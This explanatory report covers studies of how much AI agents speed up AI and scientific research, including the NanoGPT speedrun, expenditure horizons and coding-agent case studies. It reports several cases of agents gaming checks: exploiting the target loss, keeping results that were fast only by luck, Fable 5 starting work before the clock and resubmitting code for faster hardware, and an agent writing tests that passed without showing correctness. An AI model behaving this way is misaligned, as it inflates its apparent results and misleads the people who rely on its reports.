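In April 2026 a researcher at METR, with help from Claude Code, classified each idea in the first 77 records by its depth (how far from obvious it was) and its origin. The table gives one or two examples of each depth. The figures for time savings come from Brunborg's list of records and *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026).

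| Depth | Meaning | Example | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Using a library or changing a setting | Upgrading PyTorch | 8% |
| Shallow | Using a library or changing a setting | Lowering a cap on the model's raw scores from 30 to 15 | 4.8% |
| Moderate | Adapting something in a way that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three stages | 2.0% |
| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of one from another field | Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens | 5.3% |
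| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimiser | 21% |

The depth of the idea behind a change is a poor guide to how much time the change saves. Lowering one number from 30 to 15 saved almost as much time as adding the Bigram Hash Embedding, which required an original idea.

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. Speedups multiply, so this leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper changes, including Muon. The split by origin is similar. METR credits a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported unchanged, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. Inventions therefore account for about 0.7 of the five doublings in speed.

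But contestants used up the existing techniques that were easy to import early on. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. An agent joining now therefore faces a harder problem than the people who joined in 2024.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. Hiverge saved 1.2%, Locus 0.9%, Aster 0.5% and Station 1.3%, just under 4% in total. Companies built all four systems specifically for this kind of research. METR rated their changes shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. METR also notes that four randomly chosen human records from the same period might look much the same. Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts failed, how much computing power the companies used or how closely people directed the work.

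Station found a bug that contestants had worked around for months without noticing. The compiled version of the training code ignored one of its settings.

### What a 1% improvement costs a person

To judge whether agents are good at this, we need to know how much effort the same gains took people. For a study published in July 2026, METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants about six of their records.

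| Change | Time saved | Hours | Where the hours went |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smear gate, which autoresearch later added to nanochat | 0.7% | 25 | About 20 spent looking for a hypothesis, most of the rest on tuning |
| A faster calculation inside Muon | 0.3% | 16 | Nearly all on tuning a method from a paper |
| A more selective form of weight decay | 1.3% | 5 | A one-line change from a paper, then tuning |
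| Increasing the batch size in stages | 2.0% | 40 | Mostly reading and experiments |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2.4% | 28 | Mostly reworking and coding an old idea |
| Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention | 3.1% | 28 | Trying about 30 ideas, most of which failed |

In at least four of these cases, writing the code took a small part of the time. One contestant told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." An assistant that wrote the code instantly would have saved little time, whether or not the code was novel.

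The six records took 142 hours and saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records for which METR had the contestants' own figures. Correcting for that gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

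The work needed for a 1% gain changed surprisingly little as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, but it did depend on where the idea came from. By the AI's estimates, a 1% gain took about two hours of work with an imported idea and roughly eight times as long with an invented one.

The real cost is probably higher than $2,500, because METR did not count the roughly 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and chatting about the contest. It also left out the work of the researchers whose papers contestants borrowed from.

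### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR then compared people with agents using a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which human work on an optimisation problem becomes better value than an AI agent's. Below that budget, a dollar spent on the agent buys more improvement than a dollar spent on human work.

METR started six models from record 78, which was 85.56 seconds. Each had up to five days, 32 GPUs and a budget of about $10,000 that covered the model and its experiments. The agents could test a change as many times as they liked. Afterwards, METR reran each apparent advance at least 40 times.

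The reruns mattered because training times vary by chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had kept results that were fast only by luck, and their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The gains from the two newest models remained, at about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300. Human labour costs $2,500 per 1%, so $3,300 of it would buy the same gain, which makes Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon $3,300. By $10,000 it had gained only a little more, whereas people would have reached 4%. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

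These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR has probably underestimated the hours people put in, and if so, the agents are better value than the headline figures show. But the agents' gains, at 1.5%, are small however many hours people worked. The next 13 records in the contest cut the time by 21%, from 85.56 to 67.56 seconds, though many people worked on those and some may have used AI.

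METR asked the maintainer of the contest's code to review the agents' work. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the GPUs, which saved about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 found the problem by timing each training step. Opus 4.8's largest gain came from shortening the training schedule by about 60 steps and giving more of it to the final stage, in which the model reads longer passages. The maintainer would have accepted both changes. So agents can find real improvements that skilled people have overlooked.

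Other changes exploited the target loss of 3.28. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, and Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end until a check happened to show 3.28. The maintainer rejected these changes as brittle. Without the changes the maintainer would have rejected, Opus 4.8's gain falls to about 0.9% and GPT-5.5's to about 0.5%.

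Most of the rest was tuning. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, largely by varying the same few settings. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models than the changes people tend to make.

The agents were also wasteful. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. By comparison, one contestant METR interviewed spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records. METR expects better software around the agents to make their gains cheaper but doubts it would make them much larger.

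### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, use a comparison to apple-picking to explain why running an agent ten times doesn't give ten times the gain, even if the agent can beat a person with the first $1,000. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach the whole tree. Once the lower branches are bare, adding more robots of the same height doesn't bring in any more apples.

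In their model, the share of improvements still undiscovered is

λ × e^(−(*h* + *a*)) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*h*)

Here λ is the share of improvements that the agent can find, *h* is the money spent on people multiplied by the rate at which they find improvements, and *a* is the same product for the agent. The first term covers improvements that both people and the agent can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

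Suppose, for example, that 40% of the improvements are within the agent's reach (λ = 0.4), and that the agent searches ten times as fast per dollar, so that $1,000 adds 1 to *a* but only 0.1 to *h*. The shares discovered would be:

| Money spent | Agent alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon is just over $5,000. A second $5,000 spent on the agent would find almost nothing.

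It makes sense to stop paying for the agent well before the horizon, once the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a person. In this example, that happens at about $1,800. By then the agent has found a third of the improvements, which would have cost about $4,050 in human labour, so it has saved roughly $2,250.

Cunningham and Shetty contrast this with the usual models of AI-assisted research, in which better AI makes all later progress faster. In their model, each new generation of agents brings a jump, and people then continue from the improved position at their old rate. They expect real progress to look smoother, partly because companies release new models often and partly because human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

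*RE-Bench*, an earlier METR test from 2024, showed the same pattern. It consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, at which 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The experts made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. Agents did better than people when both had small time budgets and worse when both had large ones. The speedrun is a harder case because people have already optimised its code heavily, and the agents of mid-2026 stopped finding improvements after a gain of 1% or 2%.

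The model describes how agents run out of improvements but doesn't explain why, because a low apple is by definition one the agent can reach. An improvement might be out of reach because nobody has done anything like it, because it takes a lot of compute to test, or because it only works after several other changes. Cunningham and Shetty themselves suspect that slow feedback is the obstacle in pretraining.

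The estimates of how much agents can achieve are also imprecise. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of an agent in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another.

### Rediscovering what people found

Researchers can also start an agent from old code and see how much of the later human progress it recovers, but the test is contaminated if the model has already seen the later records in training. METR first ran agents from record 12, set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with one from record 14. GPT-5.5 named no sources, but several of its changes closely resembled later records. METR set those runs aside and moved the start to record 78. None of the models showed knowledge of records after that one.

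Intology, the company behind Locus, took the older-code approach in *NanoGPT-Bench*. It gave Codex, Claude Code and Karpathy's autoresearch about 2.7 days on one server without internet access. The agents recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made in five months, and spent most of their computing on tuning. Claude Code and autoresearch often reasoned about deeper changes to the training method but tended not to implement them.

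That reluctance could mean the agents found novel code hard to write, but it could also be a sensible response to the scoring. A new setting gives a result after one run, whereas a new method often makes performance worse until someone retunes the settings around it.

A related contest counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants may change only the optimiser, the starting values and the training settings, so low-level engineering doesn't help. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on it for about two weeks with internet access and carried out about 10,000 runs. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the best human entry at the time. An important part of its recipe was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contestant had just published. In one round, Prime Intellect had the agents check that every idea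 was new before trying it, and in that round neither agent improved even on the starting code.

The agents also discarded good ideas too soon. The SOAP optimiser looked poor in the first round, possibly because the agents had not adjusted basic settings such as the learning rate for it. Part of SOAP later appeared in both agents' best recipes. In this case the agents had the idea and wrote the code, but misread the experiment.

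By August, people had cut the record to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested how close 18 models could get to the human record, this time without the internet, starting from a basic recipe that needed 3,290 steps. Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one.

| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run |
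|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps after a day, so Fable 5's early lead over Opus 5 could be luck. Its final lead is too large to be luck, but Fable 5 also ran three times as long. METR's July study included neither model, and the study's horizons probably understate what the best agents could do by late summer.

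Fable 5's 82% is not directly comparable with the 9.3% in NanoGPT-Bench, because the contests, starting points and models all differ. It also does not mean that Fable 5 could have set the human record. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and all the successful ingredients resembled published ones. A newer model may simply have been trained on more of the relevant papers.

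Almost every model came up with the same good ideas, but the stronger models got more out of them through careful experiments. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped together. Opus 5 set a new best by retrying a setting after other parts of the recipe had changed. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run, or mistook the effects of their own bugs for flaws in the idea. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of such bugs.

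Kimi K3 made a similar mistake with SOAP but partly recovered. When its version performed terribly, it tested the code on a tiny artificial problem and found an error. Fixing the error lowered the loss from 4.79 to 3.57, still worse than Muon's 3.31, and Kimi K3 dropped the method. As with the attempts at SDPO, it was hard at first to tell a coding mistake from a bad idea.

The software around the model seems to matter less. *Prime Agent* (2026) compared two such programs with each of three models on the step-counting contest and found that the choice of program had little effect on the final records compared with chance variation.

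### Fable 5 and the image contest

In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible on one GPU, Fable 5 went beyond tuning. The classifier must reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. Hiverge held the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts to beat it, without internet access.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the record code. Given an older, slower entry, they mainly shortened the training schedule. Fable 5 cut the record time by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds, with the help of progressive resizing. It trained first on pictures shrunk from 32 × 32 pixels to 24 × 24, then on slightly larger ones, and used the full size only at the end. The early steps run much faster, which saves more time than the few extra steps add.

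Progressive resizing is common in contests that use larger images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 entries. Under METR's classification, it would count as an imported or adapted idea, the kind that also produced most of the speedrun's gains. Four of Fable 5's five attempts included some form of it, so the discovery was not a fluke.

The other two models also came up with the idea. Opus 4.8 listed it as a possible speedup, but then wrongly recalled that an existing entry already used it and never tested it. Both models could almost certainly have written the few lines of code it takes, so they lacked only the judgement to try it.

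Fable 5's results needed a good deal of checking because it prepared data before the clock started, paused for a minute to let the GPU cool, and resubmitted identical code in the hope of getting a faster machine. These tricks raised its apparent gain to 22%, nearly three times the gain that remained after people removed their effects.

### The fall to 6.7 seconds

The largest improvement since the start of 2025 came after all these studies. In October 2026 Brunborg cut the NanoGPT record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by using the server's CPUs, which had been mostly idle. The CPUs process 37 billion tokens of text to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints while it trains, and learns how much weight to give them.

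The hints work because web pages contain repeated text. The loss falls from around 4 to below 0.2 on some passages from the Bible and *Moby-Dick*, but most of the gain comes from more ordinary text, such as advertisements and birthday wishes.

Counting which words follow which is one of the oldest techniques in language modelling, and earlier records had already used tables of short token sequences. So the record used an old idea in an unexpected place, as Fable 5's did on a smaller scale. Brunborg presents the work as his own, though a coding assistant may have helped with the programming.

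A jump this large also undermines METR's estimate of what human improvements cost. Going from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 is equivalent to about 178 successive cuts of 1%, which would cost some $440,000 at $2,500 each. METR had cautioned that its method suits problems where progress is regular. If people occasionally make leaps like this, their work yields more on average than the steady run of small records suggested, and agents that find only small improvements compare less well with them.

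### From a small model to a large one

A trick that saves seconds when training a 124-million-parameter model may not help with one a thousand times larger. Muon did carry over, and developers have used it to train models such as Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The agents' changes seem less likely to carry over, since many of them adjust settings for one particular model and target loss.

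The speedrun also makes agents look more useful than they would be in research where testing ideas is slow and expensive. A training run takes a minute or two, and an agent can repeat it until the result is clear. Testing a change to the pretraining of a leading model may cost millions of dollars in computing. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to contribute less to pretraining than to work with quick results, such as improving prompts.

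A shortage of ideas seems to limit agents even where results are quick to check. In *Athanor* (2026), agents ran the later stages of a model's training on their own, using public data and about $12,000 of computing. Once they could run experiments without trouble, the clearest remaining limit was that their ideas were too similar.

All these tests compare people with agents working alone, although most researchers would work with an agent. METR expects a person with an agent to do better than either alone, provided the person uses it sensibly, but has not measured this on the speedrun. The hours contestants spent roughly indicate how much an agent would help. Nearly all of the 16 hours spent on the faster Muon calculation went into tuning a published method, and an agent could have done most of that. The smear gate took 25 hours, of which about 20 went into finding the idea. An agent that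 did everything else would have saved at most five hours, a speed uplift of 1.25.

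## Researchers at work with AI: a trial, a survey and scientific software projects

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, also tested people and AI models working together on research code. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training for a narrower purpose. METR randomly assigned each person one of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

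### One task, two models

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved in eight hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This figure compares two models, whereas speed uplift usually compares work with and without AI. To get the full uplift from Fable 5, we would multiply 1.8 by the uplift from Opus 4.6, which the pilot did not measure. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast as they are without AI, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them to 0.84 of their normal speed, as older tools did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 still makes them 1.5 times as fast.

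Everyone had a capable model, so METR avoided the main problem of its second trial, which was that many developers refused to work without AI. Everyone also did the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks AI helps with most or switch to easier ones.

The clock counted only active human time, so a model that can work longer without supervision does well on this measure, even if it uses more computing power or finishes later.

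A 1.8-fold speed-up can also mean only a small difference in the finished scripts. Suppose a script takes 60 minutes to run at first, and people with Opus 4.6 cut that to 30 minutes after four hours of work and 28 after eight. If people with Fable 5 cut it to 28 minutes after 4.4 hours and 26 after eight, they reach 28 minutes 1.8 times as fast, but their final script takes only 7% less time to run.

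Like the speedrun, this task has an exact goal, and running the script shows whether a change worked. The script is research code, but well-known techniques can speed it up, so the result is weak evidence about novel code. METR could test the effect of novelty with the same design by setting two tasks that take equally long by hand, one routine and one that requires a new method. If Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.6 were smaller on the task requiring a new method, newer models would be improving more slowly at novel work.

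### What 349 technical workers reported

METR's survey covered a much wider range of work. Its 349 technical workers included 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, and 48 founders and managers. Their median answers were a factor of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value.

METR asked several questions about value, including how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median respondent retrospectively put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, put it at 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

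Researchers, academics and PhD students made up 57% of the sample. The median could not have been above 1 if none of them had reported a gain, so at least some of them think AI makes their work more valuable. That gain may come from the routine parts of their jobs, though. METR found larger reported gains among people who used AI more, had used it for longer or worked at startups. It does not list researchers or software engineers among the groups with larger gains, so the survey does not show which of the two benefits more.

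METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff, having seen the results of its first trial, know how easily people overestimate AI's help. But it also suggests that they may do different kinds of task, or have fewer chances to switch to work that AI does well. Much of their work is research, so either of these last two explanations would fit the view that AI helps less with research.

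The highest answers in the survey are doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have unusual views about AI. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

### Why transcripts give only an upper limit

Researchers can estimate time savings from records of coding sessions instead of relying on people's impressions. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, all produced in January 2026. Deng measured the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. GPT-5 read a summary of each session and estimated how long an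 experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand.

For example, if someone typed messages in six of these periods and GPT-5 estimated the work at five hours, the time saving would be fivefold. METR gives several reasons why people's real time savings were probably much smaller than the 1.5-fold to 13-fold savings this method produced.

People use an agent for only part of the day, so their overall speedup is smaller than their speedup on coding. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings does in eight hours what would otherwise take 16 + 4 = 20 hours, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

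Some of the work was also not worth doing by hand. One staff member judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests, accounting for about 47% of the estimated time, would not have existed without AI. GPT-5 also estimated how long a general "experienced engineer" would take, and people tend to be faster than that at their own specialities.

Finally, GPT-5's estimates were too high. Deng compared them with 34 made by staff, and most of GPT-5's were higher. One reason is that it tended to count a task as successful if the person ended the session without complaining. Several staff members also estimated their own speed-up at the end of the day, and all their figures were lower than those from the transcripts.

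The person with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the other six mostly ran one. Running several agents at once may save a lot of time, but the extra tasks may also be less valuable.

Selection is the most serious problem for research code. If METR's staff kept their most original work for themselves, the transcripts contain only the work on which they expected AI to do well. Deng's rule that GPT-5 must ignore abandoned work may have the opposite effect. The rule makes sense if an agent misunderstood a request, but researchers often code an idea, find that it doesn't help and drop it. They would have had to spend time on those ideas without AI too, so the method may miss some of the time that agents save.

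Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours by hand. These estimates cover the time needed to reproduce a finished change but exclude the time needed to work out what the change should be.

### Scientific software and its routine problems

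Scientists in other fields also write a lot of code that has little to do with new methods, and much of it works badly. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 published scripts in R, a language for statistics, in which 74% failed on their first run on a clean computer. In another study, researchers followed the installation instructions for 98 programs for analysing genes and other biological molecules, and 57% of the programs failed. Fixing such problems is routine software work, even in a laboratory doing highly original science.

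Li and colleagues collected accounts of eight projects in which scientists used coding agents, mostly to repair, speed up or rewrite existing programs. OpenAI, which makes Codex, published the collection in July 2026. The scientists described their own projects afterwards, and nobody timed the same work without AI, so the speedup can't be calculated. The accounts are more useful for learning about agents' mistakes and how people caught them.

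### Moving an immunology model to PyTorch

MHCflurry is a widely used model that predicts which fragments of a protein a cell will display to the immune system's T cells. Researchers use these predictions to design personalised cancer vaccines, for example. Its developers wanted to move the model from an ageing version of TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks, to PyTorch without changing its predictions.

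One of them, Sergey Feldman, had tried this in early 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. He moved one component in a week, over about 200 commits, and then gave up. He now thinks the job was practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's equivalent, because earlier models made too many compounding errors.

The successful attempt ran from late January to mid-March 2026. The developers began with Claude Code and added Codex when small numerical errors persisted. One agent wrote code while the other reviewed it, and they swapped roles whenever the work stalled. Together they changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files.

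The errors were hard to find because two networks can look identical and still calculate different things. Suppose a network replaces each number in a sequence with the average of that number and its two neighbours. The first number has no neighbour on its left, so the library has to supply one. For the sequence 4, 6, 8, a library that supplies a zero gets (0 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 3.3 in the first position. A library that repeats the first number gets (4 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 4.7. Both get 6 in the middle, so someone glancing at the output might not notice the difference.

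To catch such errors, the developers compared the old and new versions on 315 combinations of protein fragments and immune-gene variants. They loaded the old model's trained weights into the new code so that differences in training could not affect the comparison. All the predictions agreed within a very small margin, and the developers released the new version as MHCflurry 2.2.0.

None of this required a new scientific idea, yet the developers still had to question and check the agents' work extensively. Li and colleagues report that the agents were excellent at making the same mechanical change across dozens of files but left subtle errors throughout the code. When the agents reviewed each other's work, they sometimes encouraged each other to add unnecessary code, which introduced more bugs.

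### Fifteen quality-control tools in one program

RNA sequencing measures which genes are active by reading millions of short fragments of RNA. Scientists check the quality of the data before they analyse it. In nf-core/rnaseq, a popular set of programs, this step uses 15 separate tools that repeatedly read the same large files. Philip Ewels, who first wrote nf-core/rnaseq, used coding agents to combine all 15 into one program, RustQC, that reads the data once.

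On a sample with 186 million reads, the old tools take 15 hours and 34 minutes if they run one after another, while RustQC takes just under 15 minutes. This 60-fold speed-up is in the program's running time, not in how fast Ewels worked. He thought rewriting all the tools by hand would be an enormous task with little reward, so he might never have done it without agents.

The first version took days to write, and making its output match the old tools took another month. Ewels was inexperienced in Rust, the language the agents used, and did not review the code line by line. He ran nf-core/rnaseq once with the old tools and once with RustQC, and compared every value, column, heading and file name. Many unusual cases appeared only in full-size real data, so small test files were not enough.

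An agent that wrote the first version instantly would have saved only a few days on a project that took more than a month. Agents also helped with the later corrections, but Ewels had to supervise them closely. His attempts at such a rewrite in 2025 had failed. His experience and Feldman's fit Karpathy's change of mind about agents in late 2025.

### How scientists checked the eight projects

| Project | What the agents did | How people judged the result |
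|---|---|---|
| cyvcf2, which reads files of genetic variants | Modernised how developers build and release it | The existing maintainers evaluated the changes |
| HI.SIM, which simulates DNA data | Cut running time by 31% with small edits | The output had to be identical, byte for byte |
| hifiasm, which assembles genomes | Cut running time by 15% on real human data | The order of the DNA reads had to meet limits set in advance |
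| MHCflurry | Moved it from TensorFlow to PyTorch | Predictions had to match within a small margin |
| bayesm, a set of statistical models | Rewrote part of it in Rust, then added methods | Average results had to match the old version, with further tests for the additions |
| rustar-aligner, which finds where RNA reads belong in a genome | Rewrote more than 20,000 lines in Rust | Results had to match the original, STAR, read by read |
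| RustQC | Combined 15 tools | All output had to match the old tools |
| HelixForge, which inserts known mutations into DNA data | Redesigned the process to run on GPUs | The mutations had to appear at the intended frequency |

Most of these projects had an older program that could supply the right answer for almost any input, which makes checking much easier. With HI.SIM, the person in charge did almost nothing after the first instruction, because an exact match with the old output showed that the new output was right. The agent also built its own tests.

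Checking can be hard even with an older program to compare against. Work on rustar-aligner stalled when it agreed with STAR on about 90% of results. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the test results worse, and the agent then undid the fix. To get past this, the developers let the agent add diagnostic messages to both programs, which showed where the two programs began to treat the same piece of RNA differently. The developers also told the agent to accept worse test results for a while.

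Agreement on 10,000 reads from yeast eventually passed 99.8%. But when the developers tried the program inside nf-core/rnaseq, they found errors that had not appeared in the yeast test, including one that doubled the reported average quality of the data.

### When the method is new

Another of the projects, svb, is a library that compresses and decompresses the raw signal from nanopore machines, which read DNA by passing it through tiny holes. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute, a medical research centre, built the library with Claude Code, and it included a new method.

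The signal's format stores each number as its difference from the one before. To decode 5, +2, −1, a program calculates 5, then 7, then 6, and it can't calculate the third number until it has the second. The agent reported with certainty that existing code was already as fast as possible. Ferguson tried many alternatives anyway, since the agent could write and test each one in about an hour. He noticed that two other decoding steps could run during the waits between these additions. The combined version was 1.5 times as fast as doing the three steps separately. He then designed a version with several independent chains of additions, which can run at the same time.

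Ferguson reports that the agent handled the new parts well once he had specified them, and that most of the difficulty was in getting the standard parts right. The agent kept trying simplified methods that were wrong, and wrote tests that passed but didn't show that the code was correct. He caught these mistakes by reading the code each time.

Of the eight projects, this one comes closest to testing the claim about novel code, because the same person used the same agent for new and standard code in one small library. The result is the opposite of what the claim predicts. It fits the theory that the obstacle is having an original idea, since the agent was wrong about whether an improvement was possible but could write the code once Ferguson had found one. However, the result is only one developer's impression, and he did not time the two kinds of work.

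The additions to bayesm show how much harder it is to check code when comparing it with an older program's output is not enough. After the agents had rewritten the existing models, they added further statistical methods, which gave plausible results. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes two of the mistakes in one of these methods. The agent had inverted a control setting, so that a value of 4, for example, became 1/4. The calculation also had a bug, which the researchers found only by running the method on thousands of artificial datasets.

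This kind of test, called simulation-based calibration, starts by choosing a true value at random from the range that the method assumes. A program generates data from that value, and the method produces several guesses at it, say nine. The true value can fall in any of ten positions: below all nine guesses, above all nine or in one of the eight gaps between them. If the method is correct, the true value should fall in each position about 10% of the time over thousands of datasets. In bayesm, it fell in low positions too often, although the method's average results had looked reasonable.

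A researcher needs to know a good deal of statistics to choose and interpret such a test. The test can also be wrong. In HelixForge, a faulty check reported a problem that did not exist, and the agent changed the program in response.

Slow checking could therefore reduce the time AI saves on novel research, just as slow review can on ordinary code. Agents can quickly write the routine code around a research project, but the skill to tell whether a new result is right is scarce. Checking is easiest when the new result should match an old one.

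### The cost of a wrong result

A made-up example shows how much the total time saved can depend on checking, even when the agent writes code equally quickly. An agent saves a researcher 20 hours of coding on each of ten analyses but makes a serious mistake in one of them. If the researcher misses it and later spends 150 hours redoing work that relied on it, the total saving falls from 200 hours to 50. If ten extra hours of checking per analysis would have caught the mistake, the saving is 100 hours. If the researcher can use an older program to check each analysis in one extra hour, the saving is 190 hours.

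Researchers who don't check will think they have saved the full 200 hours until the mistake comes to light. A survey of 868 scientists who write code suggests this may be common. *More code, less validation* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) found that the best predictor of how productive people felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. Scientists also felt more productive if they had less programming experience, or made less use of testing, code review and version control (software that records every change).

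O'Brien and colleagues worry that scientists judge their productivity by how much code they get rather than by whether it is right. The survey did not measure actual output or errors, so scientists who accept long blocks of code may really be faster, perhaps because they use AI mainly for simple scripts in which little can go wrong. Testing and review seemed to compensate partly for inexperience.

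Scientists rarely have common standards for checking code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of 527 written accounts of AI use in research programming, suggests that each scientist may have to decide alone whether generated code is acceptable. It notes that coding errors have led to retractions of findings in healthcare and public policy. Li and colleagues cite a NASA climate model of Mars that had an error in its radiation code. Researchers had to correct the error and publish a new simulation of the planet's water cycle.

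Research code needed checking long before coding agents existed, because people made mistakes like these too. But AI greatly reduces the work of writing a first version, so checking takes up more of the work that remains. A fair trial on novel research code would have to keep timing until someone had established whether the result was right. METR's first trial, on ordinary software, similarly counted the time developers spent satisfying reviewers, but a new scientific result may need further experiments before anyone can be confident in it.

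## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: how much code AI writes and how much research it leads

AI laboratories write a lot of research code, and in 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published figures on how much of their work AI does. Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, and METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress.

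### Anthropic's figures side by side

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of the lines merged into the company's code | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Claude's share of code contributions | Over 90% | September 2026 |
| Merged lines per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | April to June 2026 |
| Code contributed per engineer per day | Over 45 times the 2024 level | July to September 2026 |
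| Share of research and development work led by Claude | 26% | August 2026 |

The 80% figure and the eightfold rise come from *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic uses software to work out which merged lines Claude wrote. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer.

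Anthropic reported the 90% share and the 45-fold rise in a securities filing in October, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). These figures may not measure the same things as the earlier 80% and eightfold rise. Anthropic's leaders had already put Claude's share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only merged lines. If "code contributed" means merged lines, output per engineer grew 5.6-fold in a single quarter, after growing eightfold since 2024. Some of that growth may be real, because Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time in August. A broader definition of code could explain the rest.

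The share of code credited to Claude is also hard to reconcile with the growth in total code. If an engineer now produces eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the engineer's total output in 2024. If Claude writes 90% of 45 times as much, the rest could be as much as 4.5 times the old total. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are surely not typing four times as much as before. Anthropic explains the 80% figure by saying that its software misses some of Claude's lines, and that the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated.

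At this volume, Claude's share of the code is an even poorer guide to who writes the novel code. Engineers could still be typing as much code as they did in 2024, including all the novel code, and Claude's share would be about 98%.

Anthropic arrived at the 26% by having its own models rate the company's research and development work on a scale from Epoch AI. Claude's share was under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure as one of three ways for the public to follow AI development, along with how well people oversee agents and how a company divides its computing power.

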